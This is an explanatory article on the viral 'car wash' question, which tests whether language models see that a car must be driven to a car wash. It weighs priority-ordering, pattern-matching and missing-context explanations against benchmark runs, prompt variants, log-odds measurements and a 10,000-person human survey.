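# Why language models give the usual answer when the scenario rules it out: priority ordering, pattern matching or missing context

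## The car wash question and how a model comes to answer it

The car wash question is a one-line test of practical reasoning for large language models, the programs behind chat assistants. A user named Kévin (@knowmadd) posted it on the social network Mastodon on 15 February 2026, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). He wrote that he wanted to wash his car and the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. He tried the question on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk. The post soon reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where it drew 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), an early experiment on the question.

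The intended answer is "drive", however short the distance, because someone who walks to the car wash arrives without a car to wash. Kévin's wording never states where the car is, but it offers driving as an option, so the natural reading is that the car is with the asker, 50 metres from the car wash. However, IBM's article *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a social media user who dismissed the test as a "stupid and unclear example".

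The wrong answers tend to be fluent and well organised. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a reply from Google's Gemini that called walking "faster and more convenient". It also reproduces a reply from the Chinese model DeepSeek that called the question "trickier than it sounds" but still recommended walking, except for people who have trouble walking. In Opper AI's poll *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters*, Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave the need to find parking as a reason not to drive. These replies compare driving and walking as ways to cover 50 metres but omit that the car is also what needs washing.

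The car wash question helps define some terms. A *constraint* is a fact about the scenario, stated or implied, that rules out an otherwise attractive answer. Here, the constraint is that the car must be at the car wash. A *salient cue* is a prominent detail that points to the usual answer, in this case the 50 metres. The *high-prior answer* is the one a model favours for questions of this kind before the details of the scenario affect its answer. For a short trip with a choice between walking and driving, the high-prior answer is "walk", which would be good advice if the destination were a bakery. A *prompt* is the text a person submits to the model, and a *prompt variant* is a version with one element added, removed or reworded to see whether the answer changes.

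Many versions of the question online differ in more than one respect, so they are not variants in this strict sense. The one in MotorBiscuit's *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot* has 40 metres instead of 50, puts the distance first, and measures it "from my home". IBM's has 100 feet. Jo used 100 metres, to match a public set of tests by the programmer Ryan Allen, and cautioned that the longer distance might make it slightly easier for a model to answer "drive". When one model passes one version and another model fails a different version, the difference may come from the wording as much as from the models.

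A related difficulty arose in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in mathematical logic. They had to write down what each action changes and also the many things it leaves unchanged. This is the frame problem. Logicians have largely solved the technical version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Frame Problem*, but philosophers drew from it the wider question of how a reasoner tells which of countless facts matter to a task. A robot that lifts a cup out of a cupboard can ignore the room temperature, but it needs to take account of a spoon in the cup. The car wash question involves both problems. Walking leaves the car where it was, which is the kind of non-effect McCarthy and Hayes had to spell out, and answering correctly requires recognizing that this unstated fact matters. Jo also draws this parallel, but it is loose because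 a language model does not keep a list of facts to update.

### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The loop has no separate step for checking whether a plan would work. Any checking has to happen while the model computes the probabilities, or in text it writes before its answer.

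Each new token depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier words. Jo gives an example from replies that had to begin by naming the task. If the task is described as getting the car to the car wash, "drive" follows easily, but if it is described as getting the person there, "walk" becomes plausible again. Jo inferred this from the replies and did not look inside the model.

The software usually picks the next token by *sampling*, a random draw in which likelier tokens come up more often, so the same prompt can produce "walk" one time and "drive" the next. In *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, the Hacker News user felix089 asked each model the same question ten times, and OpenAI's GPT-5 answered correctly in seven of the ten runs. A single run could have shown either a right or a wrong answer, and even ten runs give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for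 the true success rate runs from about 40% to 89%.

*Temperature* is the setting that controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability towards the top-scoring token, and at 0 the software always picks it. Jo ran each condition 20 times at 0.7, explaining that results at 0 would have been close to all or nothing, which would have hidden any change that made "drive" more likely without making it certain.

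Companies that build products on a model usually place a *system prompt* before the user's question, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. Jo came to the car wash question through a product with such a prompt. InterviewMate, a coaching tool for job interviews, answered "drive" in a routine test, while every standalone model Jo tried answered "walk". Its system prompt contained a role description, a framework for structuring answers, a profile of the user and material retrieved from documents, and Jo could not tell which of these had changed the answer. A reported answer is hard to interpret without knowing what text came before the question. felix089 used no system prompt, so those runs test the models' default behaviour.

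Many models can also produce *written reasoning* (or chain of thought), intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Some products offer it as a "thinking" setting. It can change the answer because a sentence about where the car has to be, once written, becomes part of the text from which the model computes the probabilities of "walk" and "drive". Chris Hay, an IBM scientist interviewed in the company's article, said that the models that fail are typically small or have thinking switched off, and that using more tokens on the problem makes a correct answer more likely. This is an expert's impression, unsupported by figures.

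The reasoning a model writes can influence its verdict only if it comes before the verdict. ChatGPT's reply to MotorBiscuit began "At 40 meters, definitely walk" and then gave practical reasons: walking would take about 30 seconds, and driving would take longer once you count starting and parking. Those sentences came after the verdict, so they cannot have produced it. Reasoning written before a verdict can still leave out some of what influenced it.

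### Reading a preference as a number

Researchers can estimate how strongly a model leans towards "walk" by sampling it many times, but with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, they can read the probabilities directly. Li and colleagues gave seven such models the car wash question at 100 metres, began the reply with "Final:", and measured the probability that each of the two answer words would come next. For each word, they added up the probabilities of its different token forms, such as with and without a leading space. The models generated no text, so random sampling did not affect the result.

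They expressed the preference as *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

log-odds = ln( p(walk) / p(drive) )

Zero means an even split, a positive number means "walk" is more probable, and a negative number means "drive" is more probable. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B averaged +2.2 over six phrasings of the question. The scale is logarithmic and e to the power 2.2 is about 9, so "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive", which gives it a probability of about 90%.

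The main advantage of log-odds is that they can reveal the effect of a prompt edit even when the sampled answers stay the same. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family, averaged +13.8, or odds of nearly a million to one for "walk". An edit could lower that score by several points without changing any sampled answer.

Temperature divides the log-odds, at least for a one-word answer. At a temperature of 0.7, Qwen3.5-27B's +2.2 becomes about +3.1, and the share of "walk" rises from 90% to 96%. At 0, the share would be 100%, although the underlying preference is the same.

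The 90% is a share of the two words' combined probability, so it leaves out any other way the reply might have begun. It also applies only to the point before the model has written any reasoning. The same model might first write a paragraph about the car and then answer "drive".

### Why one answer does not show its cause

An assistant that answers "walk" may have weighed the short distance before checking whether walking would meet the goal, repeated the answer that usually goes with such wording, or assumed that the car was already at the car wash because the question didn't say where it was. A model that usually gets the question right will also occasionally answer "walk" because its answers are sampled at random. The explanation given with the answer doesn't show which of these happened, since a paragraph on how short 50 metres is could come from a model that never took the car into account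 or from one that assumed the car was already there.

A model can also give the right answer without taking into account that the car has to be at the car wash. In Opper AI's poll *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 8,500 meters*, 44 of 46 votes went to "drive". Amazon's Nova Lite justified its vote by the time and physical effort of walking so far, and did not mention that the car had to be there. By that reasoning, the model should answer "walk" if the car wash is next door. Li and colleagues point out that a model may instead have learned that "drive" is the safe answer to walk-or-drive questions. The training data may also have included the question and its answer, since the question went viral. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, told the company's magazine that the test no longer works because "it's been learned."

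Researchers can learn more by comparing answers to prompts that differ in one element. If they change only the distance and the answer changes from "walk" to "drive", the distance was affecting the answer. If they change only the errand, so that it no longer requires the car, and the answer stays the same, the need for the car probably wasn't determining the answer. Each comparison needs repeated runs or a log-odds score, because otherwise a chance difference between two sampled answers could be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

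Changing only one element of a prompt is harder than it sounds. Li and colleagues wrote a version of the car wash question meant to make the constraint explicit. It adds that the car is at home, but it also asks how to get the car to the car wash instead of whether to walk or drive. A better score on that version could come from either change, and they acknowledge that the comparison is confounded. In a later set of prompts, they kept the question, the goal and the answer options fixed and edited only the fact that mattered. The prompts in one pair differ by a single word, with a couch that is too heavy to carry replaced by a lamp.

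## What each explanation claims and predicts

Editing a prompt helps choose between explanations only if they predict different results. People give three explanations for the answer "walk," often in loose, overlapping terms. On the *priority-ordering account*, the model has the constraint available but settles on the salient cue first or gives it more weight. On the *pattern-matching account*, the answer comes from learned associations between wording and frequent answers, and the model never works out whether the constraint applies. On the *missing-context account*, the prompt doesn't settle the question, so the model fills the gap with an assumption that differs from the asker's.

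### Priority ordering

The phrase "priority ordering" appears in *The Car Wash Test*, a blog post whose author put a 100-metre version of the question to several assistants. ChatGPT answered wrongly and needed two more turns to see the point. In a separate chat, the blogger then showed ChatGPT every model's reply and an article about the viral test. According to the post, ChatGPT called the failure a priority ordering problem and said that language models "optimize before grounding", meaning that they look for the best way to cover 100 metres before checking what the trip requires. Gemini 3 Pro instead said that the models had gone straight to the common pattern that short distances suit walking.

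ChatGPT's explanation is a hypothesis about the failure, not evidence that the hypothesis is true. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces an explanation in a further computation that starts from the answer it has already given. This computation may not draw on whatever produced the answer. The link was weaker still in the blogger's case, because the explanation came in a new chat and after the publication of an article on the same failure. ChatGPT may have reworded the article. It may also have written what people usually write about such mistakes, a risk that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes for self-explanations in general. The blogger didn't test either of the conditions that *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) sets for believing a model's report about itself: the report has to match what the model does, and it has to arise from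 the process it describes.

Researchers have proposed similar explanations on other grounds. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may compare costs, distances or schedules without first checking whether its plan can achieve the user's goal. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) calls the failure a "routing" problem, meaning that the model represents the constraint internally but the information does not reach the decision.

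These descriptions cover two different processes. One is *early commitment*, in which the model settles on an answer before checking whether it would work. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, gives an example from a product whose system prompt included the instruction "Lead with specifics". The reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." After further reasoning, it ended by recommending driving, because the car was what needed washing. Jo describes the later reasoning as a rationalisation of the first verdict, but the reply contradicts that verdict, so the example shows that the model answered too early but could still abandon its answer.

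A model might also commit to an answer early without showing it in the text. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes cases where the written reasoning is often sound and mentions the decisive premise, but the final answer follows an earlier commitment. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity. It could predict whether a model would call an external tool, sometimes before the model wrote any reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that a readable early signal does not show when the model committed. The signal might reflect a leaning that later reasoning could still reverse.

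The other process is *underweighting*, in which the constraint influences the answer, but too little. A simple way to write this is as a difference between two terms:

log-odds of "walk" = pull of the cue − pull of the constraint

Suppose the short distance contributes 7 towards "walk" and the need for the car contributes 5 against it. The result is +2, so the model still favours "walk". If the answer had been fixed before the constraint had any influence, the need for the car would contribute zero.

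About one failure in ten in Jo's first experiment looks like underweighting, because the reply acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One of these replies added, "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive." In about 70% of failures, the reply treated the question as one about distance and didn't mention what had to be at the destination. Those replies fit early commitment better than underweighting, but they fit pattern matching equally well. In either case, the text of a reply is uncertain evidence of how the model reached its answer. When a model answers in a single word, "early" can refer only to stages of computation inside the model, which can't be seen in the reply.

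### Pattern matching

In its broadest sense, "pattern matching" describes everything a language model does, because the model learned from the statistics of text. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, treats a model as a mapping from each context to probabilities for the next token. On this view, output that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities rather than explicit logical steps. Even if Højer is right, the description applies equally to a model that answers "drive", so it cannot explain why a model fails one question and passes another.

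Learning from statistics also doesn't determine how a model handles a particular prompt. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) argues that next-token training can produce anything from step-by-step reasoning to statistical pattern recognition, depending on the structure of the training data. The same model may reason in steps on a well-structured task but rely on pattern recognition when the next step is ambiguous.

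The pattern-matching account makes the narrower, falsifiable claim that the wording of the car wash question triggers the answer that usually goes with such wording, without the model working out whether the errand needs the car. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) similarly contrasts retrieving responses from training based on surface features with adapting flexibly to the problem.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the idea to the car wash. They propose that "50 meters" dominates "car wash" because so many training examples connect short distances with walking, and they build a formal model on such frequencies. They acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural. They had no access to the tested models' training data, so they could not measure the frequencies or show that an imbalance caused each error. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, likewise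 attributes such errors to a default learned from "millions of examples" in which walking to a nearby place was sensible.

If wording drives the answer, an unfamiliar version of the question should make the error less common even when the logic stays the same. In one of Tang's questions, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the choice is between walking and sailing. People seldom discuss that choice, so a pattern tied to "walk or drive" should have little effect. A broader pattern, such as "if it's close, walk", would still produce the error. Defenders of the pattern-matching account could explain either result by making the pattern narrower or broader, so the account is testable only if they specify the pattern before the experiment.

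*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people also rely on pattern matching, because it suits the everyday causal problems they usually face. If so, a person and a model could both answer "walk" for the same reason.

### Missing context

The missing-context explanation is that the model may reason correctly from an assumption the asker did not intend. Kévin's question does not say where the car is. If a friend dropped it off at the car wash that morning, walking there makes sense.

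Some versions of the question omit more context than others. *The Car Wash Test* describes one from Reddit that gave the distance from the user's house and asked whether to walk or drive, without saying that the user wanted to wash a car. The blogger considered that version flawed but defended the fuller one using the conversational maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect speakers to supply the information that matters. If the asker mentions nothing unusual, the listener should assume the ordinary case, in which the car is with the asker, it runs, and the asker wants to wash it at the nearby car wash.

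Grice's reasoning can also support walking. People rarely ask questions whose answers are obvious to them, so a cooperative listener may infer that walking is a real option and imagine a situation in which it is. But anyone who makes that inference has already noticed that the car normally has to be there, and would probably mention it ("if your car is already there, walk"). A bare recommendation to walk shows no sign of this. Also, if the asker's car were already at the car wash, they would need a second car to drive there.

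Another of Tang's questions supplies most of the missing context. The asker has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. Since the car still has to be returned, it is presumably not at the agency yet. The missing-context explanation therefore predicts few errors, but the eight models Tang tested averaged only 40% correct on the five questions of this type.

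*Missing knowledge* is a separate explanation, in which the model does not know that a car has to be at a car wash to be cleaned there. Such a model would fail even if the prompt specified exactly where the car was. Researchers can test for this by asking about the ignored fact alone, for example whether a car wash can clean a car that is still at home. Hu and colleagues added separate factual questions to part of their benchmark, and Wu and colleagues asked models about the relevant facts again without the original task. Both teams concluded that models often have the knowledge they fail to use.

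### What each account predicts

The table assumes a model that answers "walk" to the original question. It shows how each edit should affect the answer and what a researcher could learn from the result.

| Variant | Priority ordering | Pattern matching | Missing context | What the result can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the constraint | More "drive" | More "drive" | More "drive" | None of the three accounts |
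| Add an irrelevant clause | Little change | Little change, unless the clause disturbs the familiar wording | No change | None of the three; it shows the effect of adding text |
| Supply background facts, such as where the car is | Small gain | Small gain | Large gain | Missing context from the other two |
| Make the model name the goal first | Large gain | Gain if the new words go with "drive" | Little gain | Missing context from the other two, in part |
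| Force the answer first | More "walk" if the model would otherwise reason first | More "walk" if the model would otherwise reason first | Little change | Missing context from the other two, in part |
| Vary the distance | Less "walk" as distance grows | Less "walk" as distance grows | Less "walk" as distance grows | None by direction alone |
| Remove the constraint | Still "walk" | Still "walk" | Still "walk" | For models that answer "drive": use of the constraint from a habit of choosing "drive" |
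| Ask for the ignored fact alone | Correct | Usually correct | Correct | Missing knowledge from all three |
| Ask people | Mostly "drive" | Mostly "drive", unless people follow the same pattern | Divided answers | Missing context from the other two, in part |

Supplying background facts is the most direct test of the missing-context explanation. In one condition, Jo added to the prompt that the user, Sarah, was at home and that her 2022 Honda Civic was in the driveway. This tells the model where the car is without telling it that the car has to be at the car wash. If the model had been assuming that the car was already at the car wash, the error should nearly disappear. On the priority-ordering account, the gain should be small, because nothing makes the model use the new facts before it answers. A moderate gain would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the car's location was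 unclear in some runs or that the extra mention of a car gave the constraint more weight.

Asking people the question tests whether ordinary readers find it ambiguous. If nearly all of them answer "drive", the wording is clear enough for human readers, and a model that makes a different assumption is at least interpreting it unusually. If many answer "walk", they may have imagined that the car was already at the car wash, or they may have made the same mistake as the models, so researchers would have to ask for their reasons.

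### Variants that fail to separate the accounts

Stating the constraint in the prompt is the most obvious edit but one of the least informative, because an improvement would fit every explanation. Suppose the prompt adds, "The car has to be at the car wash." If the problem is priority ordering, the sentence makes the constraint more prominent and gives it more weight. If the problem is pattern matching, it adds words that often go with driving. If the problem is missing context, it suggests that the car still has to get there. If the problem is missing knowledge, it supplies the fact the model lacked. A model that still answered "walk" would be more informative, because its error would be hard to attribute to missing context or missing knowledge.

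Any extra clause might change the answer, so Li and colleagues control for this by comparing two additions to the scenario about moving a couch. One states the constraint, "the couch is far too heavy to carry", and the other is irrelevant, "the couch has a light gray fabric cover". The clauses match in length, syntax and position. If only the clause about weight improves the answer, its content matters, but all three explanations predict that.

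Making the model name its goal first looks like a better test of priority ordering. Jo used STAR, a job interview framework, to have the model write out the situation, task, action and result in that order. The model has to state the task before recommending an action, so the check can come before the verdict. Jo argues that the framework adds no information and only makes the model write down what it already has.

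That argument does not rule out pattern matching, because writing the goal adds new words to the text. After writing "get your car to the car wash", a model could reach "drive" by association with those words, without checking whether walking would work. Asking for an equally long description of the weather instead would test whether the goal's content matters or only the extra writing, but both accounts predict that the content matters. It would be more useful to have the model state the goal as "end up with a clean car", which names the purpose without mentioning moving the car. Pattern matching predicts a smaller gain from this wording.

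Forcing the model to answer first has a similar weakness. It removes any reasoning the model would have written before the verdict, which could hurt both a model that relies on that text to carry out the check and one that relies on it as a source of better associations. If the reply identifies the constraint after the verdict, the model evidently has the relevant knowledge but may not have applied it before answering.

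All three accounts also predict that "walk" becomes less likely as the distance grows. Researchers can learn more by repeating the test with an errand that does not need the car and checking whether the constraint lowers the preference for walking by the same amount at every distance.

### The gift card version

Li and colleagues suggest removing the constraint by changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash. The place, the distance and the two options stay the same, but the car no longer has to be there. The original question is the *constraint-present version*, and its right answer is "drive". The gift card question is the *constraint-absent version*, and its sensible answer is "walk".

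A model can respond to the pair in four ways:

| Washing the car | Buying a gift card | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Walk | The answer follows the constraint |
| Drive | Drive | The model over-applies the constraint |
| Walk | Walk | The model misses the constraint |
| Walk | Drive | The model gets both versions wrong |

A model that answers "drive" to both the original question and the gift card version gets full marks on a test that includes only the original. It gets the gift card version wrong, whether it favours "drive" as the safer choice or has memorised the viral answer.

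*Selectivity* is the rate of "drive" answers in the constraint-present version minus the rate in the constraint-absent version. Suppose two models both answer "drive" 95% of the time on the original question, where the errand is washing the car. When the errand involves a gift card instead, one answers "drive" 10% of the time and the other 85%. Their selectivity scores are 0.85 and 0.10, respectively.

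All three accounts predict that a model may answer "walk" both times, so this result does less to distinguish them. Log-odds can provide more information. Suppose the log-odds of "walk" are +7 for the gift card and +2 for washing the car. The change of errand has lowered them by 5 without changing the answer. That fits underweighting and counts against the strict form of early commitment, in which the constraint has no influence. However, pattern matching could produce the same shift, because "wash my car" may be more strongly associated with driving than "buy a gift card" is.

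The correct pair of answers has the same limitation. Li and colleagues define selectivity by whether the answer tracks the constraint, and don't specify how the model computes it. A model with one association for washing cars and another for buying gift cards would pass without checking the constraint. The gift card version also changes the goal of the trip, so the model could be responding to more than a single changed fact. Pairs that keep the goal fixed, such as the couch and lamp pair, avoid this second problem. If a model succeeds on many such pairs in unrelated situations, it becomes less plausible that it learned a separate association for each.

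### Where the accounts can be true together

Priority ordering concerns how a model forms an answer, while pattern matching also concerns what it learned in training, so one explanation can include both. For example, the model may give the distance too much weight because its training text so often pairs short distances with walking. Hu and colleagues combine the two this way, theorizing that a frequent association can determine the answer even when the model has the relevant facts. Tang also combines them, describing "walk" as a learned default but attributing the error to the model's failure to activate knowledge it has.

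The explanations disagree about whether the model worked out, before answering, that this errand needs the car. Underweighting implies that it did, at least in part, while pattern matching implies that it did not. Early commitment is harder to classify, because the model has the general knowledge but has not applied it by the time it settles on an answer. Researchers can barely distinguish early commitment from pattern matching using answers alone, which is one reason some of them look inside the models.

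Missing context can also combine with either of the other two explanations. When a prompt doesn't say where the car is, the model may assume a location based on frequent patterns. A small gap in the prompt may also lead the model to base its answer on the distance, when a fuller description would have given the constraint enough weight.

Different models may also fail for different reasons. In the study where they proposed the routing explanation, Li and colleagues took part of a model's internal state from a prompt that stated the constraint and copied it into the model's processing of a prompt that did not. This moved one model strongly towards the right answer and had almost no effect on another.

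## Whether the question is ambiguous: repeated runs, rewordings and human answers

The best argument for the missing-context account depends on the question being sincere. Someone who asks whether to walk presumably has a reason to consider it, so the situation may be unusual. But the car already being at the car wash would not explain the question. Driving there would take a second car, so walking would be as obvious a choice as driving is in the ordinary situation.

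The question makes more sense if it is about a preliminary trip to check the queue, compare prices or pay in advance while the car stays at home. Both options are then open, and walking is the sensible one. Some models state this reading explicitly. In *I want to wash my car*, a debate between models run by the company Opper, Perplexity's Sonar Pro said to walk if you are only going to ask about prices, and to drive when it is time to wash the car. But the question opens with "I want to wash my car", and a trip to check prices doesn't get the car washed, so the listener has to invent an errand that the asker never mentioned.

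In another Opper debate, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote that walking would make sense if the car were already there, but recommended driving, based on "the usual reading". Both models' answers included the condition under which "walk" would be right, which most "walk" replies omit.

### 53 models, ten runs each

Felix Wunderlich of Opper wrote a fuller account of the February 2026 test that felix089 posted on Hacker News. The account, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, is probably the source that later papers cite as "Wunderlich (2026)". Wunderlich describes sending the 50-metre question to 53 models with no system prompt and each provider's default settings. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and fill in a reasoning field. On a single run, 42 chose "walk" and 11 chose "drive".

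Wunderlich then ran the question ten more times on each model. Only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right at least once, and 33 were never right.

The share of right answers barely changed with repetition, from 21% on the single run (11 of 53) to 20% over the ten runs (106 of 530). Wunderlich wrote that the results "got worse". Fewer models did pass, because passing required ten right answers out of ten instead of one out of one. Repetition helped expose luck in the single run. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the single run and wrong on all ten later ones, while Zhipu's GLM-4.7 was wrong at first and then right six times in ten. Even so, a model that scores zero out of ten could have a true success rate as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level.

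A model would produce mixed scores like these if it filled a gap in the question differently from run to run. In that case, some of the explanations for "walk" should describe a situation in which walking works. Opper's *10x run results* includes a few such explanations from older Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 chose "walk" all ten times, and in five of those runs it explained the walk as a first trip to assess, prepare or pay. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once advised walking there and then driving "your newly cleaned car home", as if the car were already there.

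Other explanations don't make sense in any situation. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that walking would let the user "easily transport your car to the car wash location". Claude Sonnet 4 gave the need to drive the car there anyway as a reason to walk. Explanations like Sonnet 4's are evidence against missing knowledge, because the model wrote down the fact it supposedly lacked. They look more like cases where the model gave that fact too little weight. But most of the explanations from these older models are about distance, time, fuel and parking.

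Wunderlich doesn't specify whether the models filled in the reasoning field before or after choosing, so the preliminary trip may be a justification added afterwards. Sonar's runs are another reason not to read too much into any of the reasoning text. Its one correct answer rested on the claim that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. Its next ten runs contained the same argument, but the answer was "walk".

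### What 10,000 people answered

Many people responded to the test by saying that humans would fail it too. To check, Wunderlich had Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options and no further context. Of these, 71.5% chose "drive" and the rest, about 2,850 people, chose "walk".

Random sampling error in a survey of this size is less than one percentage point. Careless answers are a bigger worry. Rapidata places short surveys in mobile apps, where users can answer them instead of watching an advertisement, with no penalty for a wrong answer. But careless tapping is unlikely to explain all the "walk" answers. People who tap at random choose "walk" half the time, so 57% of the sample would have had to tap at random to produce that many.

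The other participants could have taken the same shortcut as the models, misread the question or pictured a preliminary trip. They had two buttons and no space for reasons, so the survey can't show how many did which. But a clear majority chose the intended answer even though the question didn't say where the car was. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the question can't be answered as written. It is also evidence against a milder defence of the models, that they fill in the missing information the way people do. A model that did so would usually answer "drive", and 33 of the 53 models never did in ten runs.

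Wunderlich compared GPT-5, which was right in seven runs out of ten, with the average human. GPT-5's score is how often one model got the question right over repeated attempts, whereas the human score of 71.5% is the share of people who got it right on a single attempt. Each person might give the same answer if asked again. Wunderlich also wrote that the human sample beat 48 of the 53 models, but the scores in the write-up show it beat 46.

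### Rewordings with counts, and anecdotes

If an unlucky phrase caused the error, other phrasings should often remove it. Li and colleagues tried six phrasings at 100 metres on their seven open-weight models, and six of the models gave "walk" higher odds than "drive" on every phrasing. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured "drive" on every phrasing, by average odds of about 11 to 1. In Wunderlich's test, the same model was right in one of ten runs. The two tests differ in distance, wording and how they collect the answer, so the gap has no single obvious cause.

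These counts make it unlikely that the exact wording of the viral post caused the wrong answers. They are weaker evidence on whether missing facts caused them, because a new phrasing can leave out the same facts. One of the six phrasings begins "I need my car cleaned" and gives the distance "from here", which still leaves the car's location unclear.

The evidence on adding the location is mostly anecdotal. Wu and colleagues print a version that measures the 50 metres "from my home", and Gemini and DeepSeek still recommended walking, but that is one reply from each. Users reported mixed results online. GPT-5.2 told one user to walk, then switched to "drive" when the user added that the car was at home. ChatGPT told another to walk even though the prompt said that the car was 50 metres from the car wash. Any single switch could be chance, so Jo's repeated runs with the car in the driveway are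 a better test.

Another user reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 always answered correctly when told that it was taking an intelligence test. This would fit the idea that models otherwise assume the question is sincere and has some unusual background. But mentioning a test might also just prompt a more careful answer.

In an informal rewording, an Opper poll asked whether to walk to the car wash or "take my car", which comes close to stating the constraint. All six models chose to take the car. The new option presents the car as something to bring along, which helps under any of the three explanations. Li and colleagues' controlled comparisons are better evidence of the effect of stating the constraint.

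Complaints about unclear wording are sometimes justified. The flawed version of the prompt, which never mentions washing a car, also appeared on Hacker News. A user posted it there after another user, lprimeisafk, reported that a model had failed the car wash test.

Another complaint is that a forced choice stops a model from asking where the car is. Opper also ran the original question as an open poll, in which 35 models could answer freely. Twenty-two answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive", so at most one did anything else. The scientists IBM interviewed were not keen on clarifying questions, and Chris Hay said that a model that kept asking them "would get annoying really quickly". A conditional answer like Sonar Pro's avoids this by covering both readings in one reply.

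### The "my car is dirty" runs

The writer Christopher Horrocks has kept a public record of replies to a different version, which begins "My car is dirty", puts the car wash 100 feet away and asks whether to walk or drive. This version requires more inference than the original, because the user never says they want to wash the car. Horrocks's *The Carwash Test* (2026) began with 20 runs on nine systems, of which about half failed. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, 2026) reports that the record had grown to 89 runs by 3 May 2026. Of these, 34 were wrong and 55 were correct, though Horrocks considered 37 of the correct answers padded or overlong.

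Each run is one question in a new chat, and the first reply counts as final. The project's methodology page lists the same model several times under different settings and dates, so 34 out of 89 is not the failure rate of any one model. The figure also doesn't show that this wording is easier than the one in Wunderlich's test, because many of the systems were newer and some had thinking switched on. Six of the runs used a longer prompt, which told Microsoft's Copilot not to search the web or the user's files.

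With thinking off, Horrocks got the same wrong reply, word for word, from GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5, and a retest on a new account confirmed it. The identical replies probably have a common source, so they shouldn't count as four independent failures. With thinking on, all the GPT models except 5.4 answered correctly, even though the question was the same and didn't say where the car was. The prompt evidently gave those models enough information to reach "drive", which counts against missing context as the explanation. This result doesn't decide between priority ordering and pattern matching, since written reasoning could help in either case.

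More reasoning didn't always help. On 27 April, Horrocks ran DeepSeek R1, which shows its reasoning. According to Horrocks, the model first reached the right answer, "drive", but then began treating the question as a riddle and switched to "walk". It had evidently worked out that the car was needed, so neither missing knowledge nor a failure to consider the constraint explains this run. Early commitment also fits poorly, at least in the text, because the right answer came first.

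Horrocks thinks a "riddle" template took over, which is a kind of pattern matching, although the pattern concerns riddles and not short distances. Missing context is another possible explanation, because the asker might want either practical advice or the surprising answer that a riddle usually has. On 3 May, R1 again called the question a riddle but kept "drive" as its answer. Horrocks credits an update by DeepSeek, but with one run on each date, chance explains the change just as well. A model that is right half the time will give a wrong answer followed by a right one in a quarter of such pairs.

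One of the 34 failures came from Mistral Medium 3.5 in its research mode, which asked four clarifying questions and declined to choose, rather than answering "walk". That reply is reasonable on the missing-context account, but Horrocks's scoring has no category for it other than failure.

### Newer models and a question that has gone viral

Posts and articles that quote the car wash question usually give the right answer beside it. Companies train models on text from the web, so a later model may learn to associate "car wash" and "walk or drive" with "drive", and answer correctly without working out whether the errand needs the car. Researchers call this *contamination*. A public repository such as Ryan Allen's, which Jo cites as a way to measure the failure across models, adds another copy of the question to the web.

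The question may also reach a model's training data through private chats, because some companies train on them. Horrocks deletes each chat for this reason, and acknowledges that Claude's good results in one setting might come from exposure, since Claude had been given this prompt more often than the other models. A model with web search can look up the question without having trained on it. In the "take my car" poll, Sonar Pro cited a published account of the car wash test and named models that pass it.

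When a model may have seen the question in training, a right answer is weak evidence of reasoning, but a wrong answer is still informative. Marina Danilevsky told IBM that the question had "been learned", but some models still got it wrong in a later Opper poll with the original wording. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "drive", while Grok 4.3 and Claude Fable 5 answered "walk". Fable 5 wrote that "you can simply walk to drop off the keys", which would work only if the car were already there. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is the newest of the four models, so the poll doesn't cover the later GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

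These polls record only one answer per model, and one answer reveals little. GPT-5.5 gave a different answer, "walk", in another Opper poll with exactly the same wording. It answered "drive" when Opper used "need to wash" and 100 metres, and "walk" when the options were "drive or just walk". The change in wording may not explain the difference between those last two answers, since the model's answer also changed when the wording stayed the same. GPT-5.2 was wrong in all ten of Wunderlich's runs but answered "drive" in a six-model poll, possibly because of an update, contamination or luck.

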